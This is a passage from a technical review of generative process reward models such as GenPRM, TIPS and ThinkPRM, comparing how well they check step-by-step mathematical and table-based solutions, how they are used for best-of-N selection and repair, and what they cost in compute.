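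TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 training solutions. The table compares this with other results from the same period. GenPRM-32B's score is from a single check, as in Fan and colleagues' comparison.

| Checker | Training as a checker | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Copying examples, then reinforcement learning | 75.8 |
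| GenPRM-32B | Copying examples | 77.6 |
| TIPS, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 77.7 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 80.3 |
| TIPS, from Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Reinforcement learning | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

The best TIPS model beats even GenPRM-32B's eight-check score of 82.6, though it has an eighth of the parameters and was trained without step labels. But it started from a newer base model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models available in late 2026.

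Fan and colleagues tested whether the model had simply become better at mathematics. Its accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a US competition, rose by only 0.8 points, while its ProcessBench score rose by 24.9. They also trained a version of the instruct model to give labels without reasoning first. That version improved by 0.7 points, while the version that reasoned improved by 13.9. Written reasoning also accounted for most of the improvement in GenPRM's component test.

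The paper gives a theoretical account of why the method works, in the form of a lower bound:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

The left side is how much information the model's reasoning contains about which steps are right. A is the uncertainty about the final result before the model reasons, B reflects how often its final prediction is wrong, and C is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the two possible results are equally likely at first, so A is 1 bit, and the model is wrong 10% of the time, so B is about 0.47 bits. If C is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The bound does not guarantee that the model's printed step labels are accurate.

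C is larger when solutions reach right answers through wrong steps. This happens in the tank example and, by Zheng and colleagues' count, in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. The best TIPS model still scores 80.0 on Omni-MATH, so the problem did not prevent good results. But its training problems came from MATH, where such solutions are probably rarer.

The method can also fail. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model kept getting better at predicting the final result, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both. GenPRM also starts from models trained on R1's reasoning, so they might benefit from the same training.

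A good F1 score does not guarantee good explanations, because the benchmark only measures whether a checker finds the right step. Two annotators with PhD-level training read 60 reviews by the TIPS model built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but explained it correctly in only 38. Nobody has reported a similar count for GenPRM, whose explanations matter when another model uses them to repair a solution.

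AgentV-RL also combines reinforcement learning with code. One pass follows the solution forwards from the problem, and another works backwards from the answer to check that it meets the problem's conditions. As in TIPS, the reward depends only on the final verdict. Zhang, Fu and colleagues did not test it on ProcessBench or against GenPRM. When it chose among 128 solutions per problem, it reached 79.0% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for its untrained base model and 70.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an older discriminative PRM. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored higher, with 95.4% to AgentV-RL's 93.3%.

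## Using the judgements to choose or repair answers, and what that costs

A user can pick the best of N sampled answers with GenPRM's judgements (best-of-N), or send the written criticism back to the policy model and ask for a better solution. *GenPRM* tests both uses on mathematics benchmarks.

### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, but GenPRM gives one per step. Three common rules take the last step's score, the average of all steps, or the lowest. Suppose two solutions get these scores:

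| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Last | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last-step and average rules select A, and the minimum rule selects B. The minimum suits mathematics, where one invalid step can invalidate everything after it, but it also gives a good solution a low score if a single correct step is wrongly marked down. One low step score affects the average less, though adding easy steps can raise a solution's average.

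The choice of rule may matter little in practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues compared these three rules and a fourth that multiplies the step scores in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025). They found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead overall.

### Choosing among solutions

Zhao and colleagues ran best-of-N on MATH, on two sets of US competition problems (AMC23 and AIME24), and on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems. The policy models that wrote the solutions were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-12b-it.

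On AMC23 and AIME24, GenPRM-7B was better at choosing among solutions than the other verifiers tested. Its advantage grew with more solutions per problem (up to 256) and more checks per solution. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the exact margins are uncertain. AIME24 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

GenPRM worked well on Gemma's solutions even though Qwen models had generated all the solutions and continuations behind its training data. If GenPRM had only learned patterns specific to Qwen models, it should have done worse on Gemma's solutions.

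A verifier can choose a right solution only if the policy model wrote one. If the policy model solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 samples have a 56% chance of including at least one right solution. Majority voting will usually fail on such a problem because the right answer appears only about once, but a good verifier can still pick it out. On easier problems the right answer is usually the most common one, so a verifier improves little on majority voting.

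### Repairing a solution

The second use is repairing answers. GenPRM checks a solution, then the policy model reads GenPRM's written analysis of each step it judged wrong and writes a new solution, which GenPRM can check in turn. Zhao and colleagues ran up to three rounds of this with two policy models, Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same four benchmarks.

After three rounds, average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.5% with GenPRM-7B as the critic, and to 47.2% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the model from which GenPRM-7B was trained. GenPRM also beat Self-Refine, a method in which the policy model criticises its own work.

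The paper reports that GenPRM's gain is 3.4 times its base model's, although the averages above give about 3.9. GenPRM's 5.8-point gain is more informative than either ratio, because the base model gained only 1.5 points, and one more point would have lowered the ratio to about 2.3.

This is the best evidence that GenPRM's explanations are useful to another model, though some of the gain may come from learning which step is wrong. Sending the policy model only the step's number would have tested this. The comparison also lacks a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens, so it can't show whether repairing a solution is better than sampling several new ones.

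The critique contains only the analysis, not the script or the model's conclusion from the script's output. In a case like the cosine problem, where only the scripts exposed the error, the policy model would receive a critique describing the step as correct.

### What a check costs

According to the longer preprint, GenPRM writes 345 to 503 tokens per step and 2,771 to 4,877 per solution. A discriminative PRM writes none.

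Checking 16 solutions to one AIME24 problem eight times each takes 128 checks of about 4,100 tokens, or roughly 526,000 tokens in total. Checking each solution once would take about 66,000. If the policy model needs 1,000 tokens to write a solution, it could write about 526 more solutions with the tokens used for the 128 checks.

Sampling more solutions doesn't always help majority voting, though. Suppose the policy model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With more samples, majority voting becomes more likely to choose the wrong one. A verifier can choose an answer that has fewer votes, so it is more useful once extra votes have stopped helping.

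The results on AMC23 fit this pattern. When Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of tokens, plain majority voting was more accurate at small token budgets and GenPRM was more accurate at large ones.

### Comparisons at equal compute

In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Singhi and colleagues compared majority voting with generative verifiers, which write out their checks. The verifiers needed up to eight times as much compute as majority voting just to match it, and even 128 times as much brought only marginal gains, according to *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

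Montgomery and colleagues then ran their own comparison. They trained a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that gives one score to a whole solution, and combined its scores with voting in two ways. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Pessimistic verification rates each answer by

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

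where N is the number of solutions and n is how many of them give that answer. The penalty is larger for rare answers.

Suppose five of eight solutions give the answer 12, with an average score of 0.6, and one gives 15, with a score of 0.9. Best-of-N picks 15. Weighted voting picks 12, by 3.0 to 0.9, as does pessimistic verification, by 0.43 to 0.38.

The table shows accuracy (%) when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 32 solutions per problem. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

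| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N did worse than plain voting on both AIME sets because, with more solutions, a wrong one is more likely to get a very high score. Combining scores with votes largely avoids this and might improve GenPRM's results too.

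Montgomery and colleagues used Heimdall as their generative verifier, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes long checks of whole solutions. They did not test GenPRM. Writing 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the small discriminative verifier added 2% to that, and checking each one once with Heimdall added more than 150%. On one graphics processor, writing the solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them with the discriminative verifier took less than two seconds, and checking each one twice with Heimdall took 57 minutes.

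With two checks per solution, Heimdall was more accurate than the discriminative verifier combined with voting only above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions. When the budget was measured in time, the crossover came at 22.5 minutes.

The abstract's largest figure, a lead of 15.3 points, comes from a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that is enough to write and score 16 solutions with the discriminative verifier, but only one or two with Heimdall. At 15.7 minutes, the lead had fallen to 2.8 points.

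The crossover for GenPRM would probably come at a different compute budget. Heimdall uses more compute than the discriminative verifier largely because it has about 21 times as many parameters. GenPRM-7B is smaller than Heimdall and writes a few thousand tokens per solution. But there was also a crossover in the AMC23 comparison, so for both verifiers, sampling more solutions and voting is generally the better use of a small budget.

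Training a checker can also make its checks shorter. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, April 2025), published the same month as the GenPRM preprint, describes another generative PRM, ThinkPRM. When reasoning models were asked to check solutions without extra training, many of their responses contained no usable verdict because the model solved the problem itself, repeated itself endlessly or reached the token limit. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks usually took under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones often took 7,000 to 8,000. After training, the checks were more accurate and mostly took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the same token budget, ThinkPRM beat an untrained judge by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench.

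### Subjects other than mathematics

Zhao and colleagues name coding and general reasoning as areas still to explore. ThinkPRM provides some early evidence on both. Its training data came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which checked solutions from PRM800K. Khalifa and colleagues kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step, about 8,000 labels in all. ThinkPRM writes one continuous review of all the steps and does not run code.

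ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it outperformed discriminative verifiers trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on a subset of GPQA and by 4.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This suggests that a verifier that reasons in writing can check work in subjects it wasn't trained on.

Lee and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared discriminative and generative verifiers, each in an ORM and a PRM version. Their generative ORM writes a check of the whole solution, then gives one verdict. They trained and tested all four verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, health and history.

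In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. Among the discriminative models, PRMs beat ORMs. The generative models beat the discriminative ones, with the generative ORM slightly ahead of the generative PRM in best-of-N. Across the 14 subjects, the generative ORM was best, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative PRM came last. The generative PRM took about 0.03 seconds per solution, compared with 0.06 for the generative ORM and 0.0005 for the discriminative models.

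One explanation from Lee and colleagues is that errors compound over long solutions. At the 2% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a checker would reject 45% of correct 30-step solutions. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. Intuitively, multiplying step scores adds their logarithms, so independent errors accumulate.

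The measurements support this more clearly for generative PRMs than for discriminative ones. The generative PRM improved less on majority voting in subjects with longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.61, compared with −0.06 for the discriminative PRM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Both PRMs, however, were less accurate on longer solutions when judging whether a final answer was right.

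PRMs also reject solutions that make a mistake and then recover. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the cases contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and both PRMs were particularly bad at predicting the outcome of these. Someone who only wants right answers therefore loses good candidates. But a PRM is meant to reject solutions with wrong steps, such as the tank solution from the first section, even when the final answer is right.

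The second explanation concerns the training data. The language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps, some of them wrongly. Lee and colleagues then discarded every check whose verdicts did not match those labels, which left few long solutions. GenPRM's consensus filter probably has the same bias against long solutions.

Lee and colleagues measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which solution lengths would have to change for one set's distribution to match the other's. The distance from the test solutions was 0.2 for the unfiltered training data, 0.5 for the generative ORM's data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. The generative PRM did worse in subjects where the shift was larger. However, relabelling the steps with a stronger model and relaxing the filter hardly reduced the distance and didn't improve the results. The filter is therefore a plausible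 but unproven cause.

These findings may not apply fully to GenPRM. Lee and colleagues used ThinkPRM's recipe, in which the model stops at the first error it finds, and left out code because they saw no direct way to extend it to subjects such as law and medicine. Consistent with ThinkPRM's results, both generative models in the study clearly beat both discriminative ones on separate medical and legal tests. ThinkPRM's own tests included no generative ORM, so they could not show whether judging each step was better than writing one overall review.

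### Questions about tables

Code is easier to apply to tables. Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, repeated GenPRM's recipe on questions about tables, keeping relative progress estimation, checks written by QwQ-32B and the consensus filter. They trained on WTQ and TabFact and tested on both, as well as on CRT, which has more complex questions, and SciTab, which requires scientific knowledge.

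The table shows each checker's step accuracy, which is the percentage of steps it judged correctly. The test set has 1,916 hand-labelled steps from 300 solutions.

| Test set | GenPRM-7B without code | GenPRM-7B with code | QwQ-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | 81.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| TabFact | 80.3 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| CRT | 71.6 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| SciTab | 75.0 | 84.9 | 84.8 |

On tables, code added 6 to 10 points, while running it added 1.2 points to GenPRM's F1 in mathematics. The measures differ, so these gains are not strictly comparable, but the gain on tables is far too large to be noise. A separate 7-billion-parameter model trained only on written analysis scored almost the same as GenPRM without code, so the gain comes from using code during the check, not from GenPRM having learned to depend on code.

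A checker that passed every step would have been right 71% of the time overall, since 1,366 of the labelled steps were correct. That figure is a baseline for the lower scores.

Tang and colleagues also examined 60 steps on which GenPRM gave different verdicts with and without code. The version with code was right on 43 of them. Scripts helped with counting, adding up columns and looking up particular cells. They caused errors when they printed a whole table instead of the relevant part, or when the model miscounted rows because of the header and so read the wrong line.

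Better step judgements did not reliably lead to better answers. GenPRM chose correct answers more often than majority voting on WTQ and TabFact, but less often on the two unfamiliar datasets, CRT (53% against 56%) and SciTab (60% against 62%). On the familiar datasets, QwQ-32B chose correct answers more often than GenPRM-7B, even though GenPRM-7B judged steps slightly more accurately.

Tang and colleagues blame their use of a plain average to combine the step scores. Each step in a mathematical solution usually depends on the ones before it, but a solution to a table question may include several lookups whose results are never used. Correct but irrelevant steps then raise the average, and harmless mistakes lower it.

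Giving more weight to the final steps improved accuracy with the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM on all four datasets, by 3.6 points on WTQ, 1.1 on TabFact, 4.6 on CRT and 2.7 on SciTab. On CRT and SciTab, the gains are larger than the amounts by which GenPRM trailed majority voting, so a better rule for combining scores might be enough for it to catch up.
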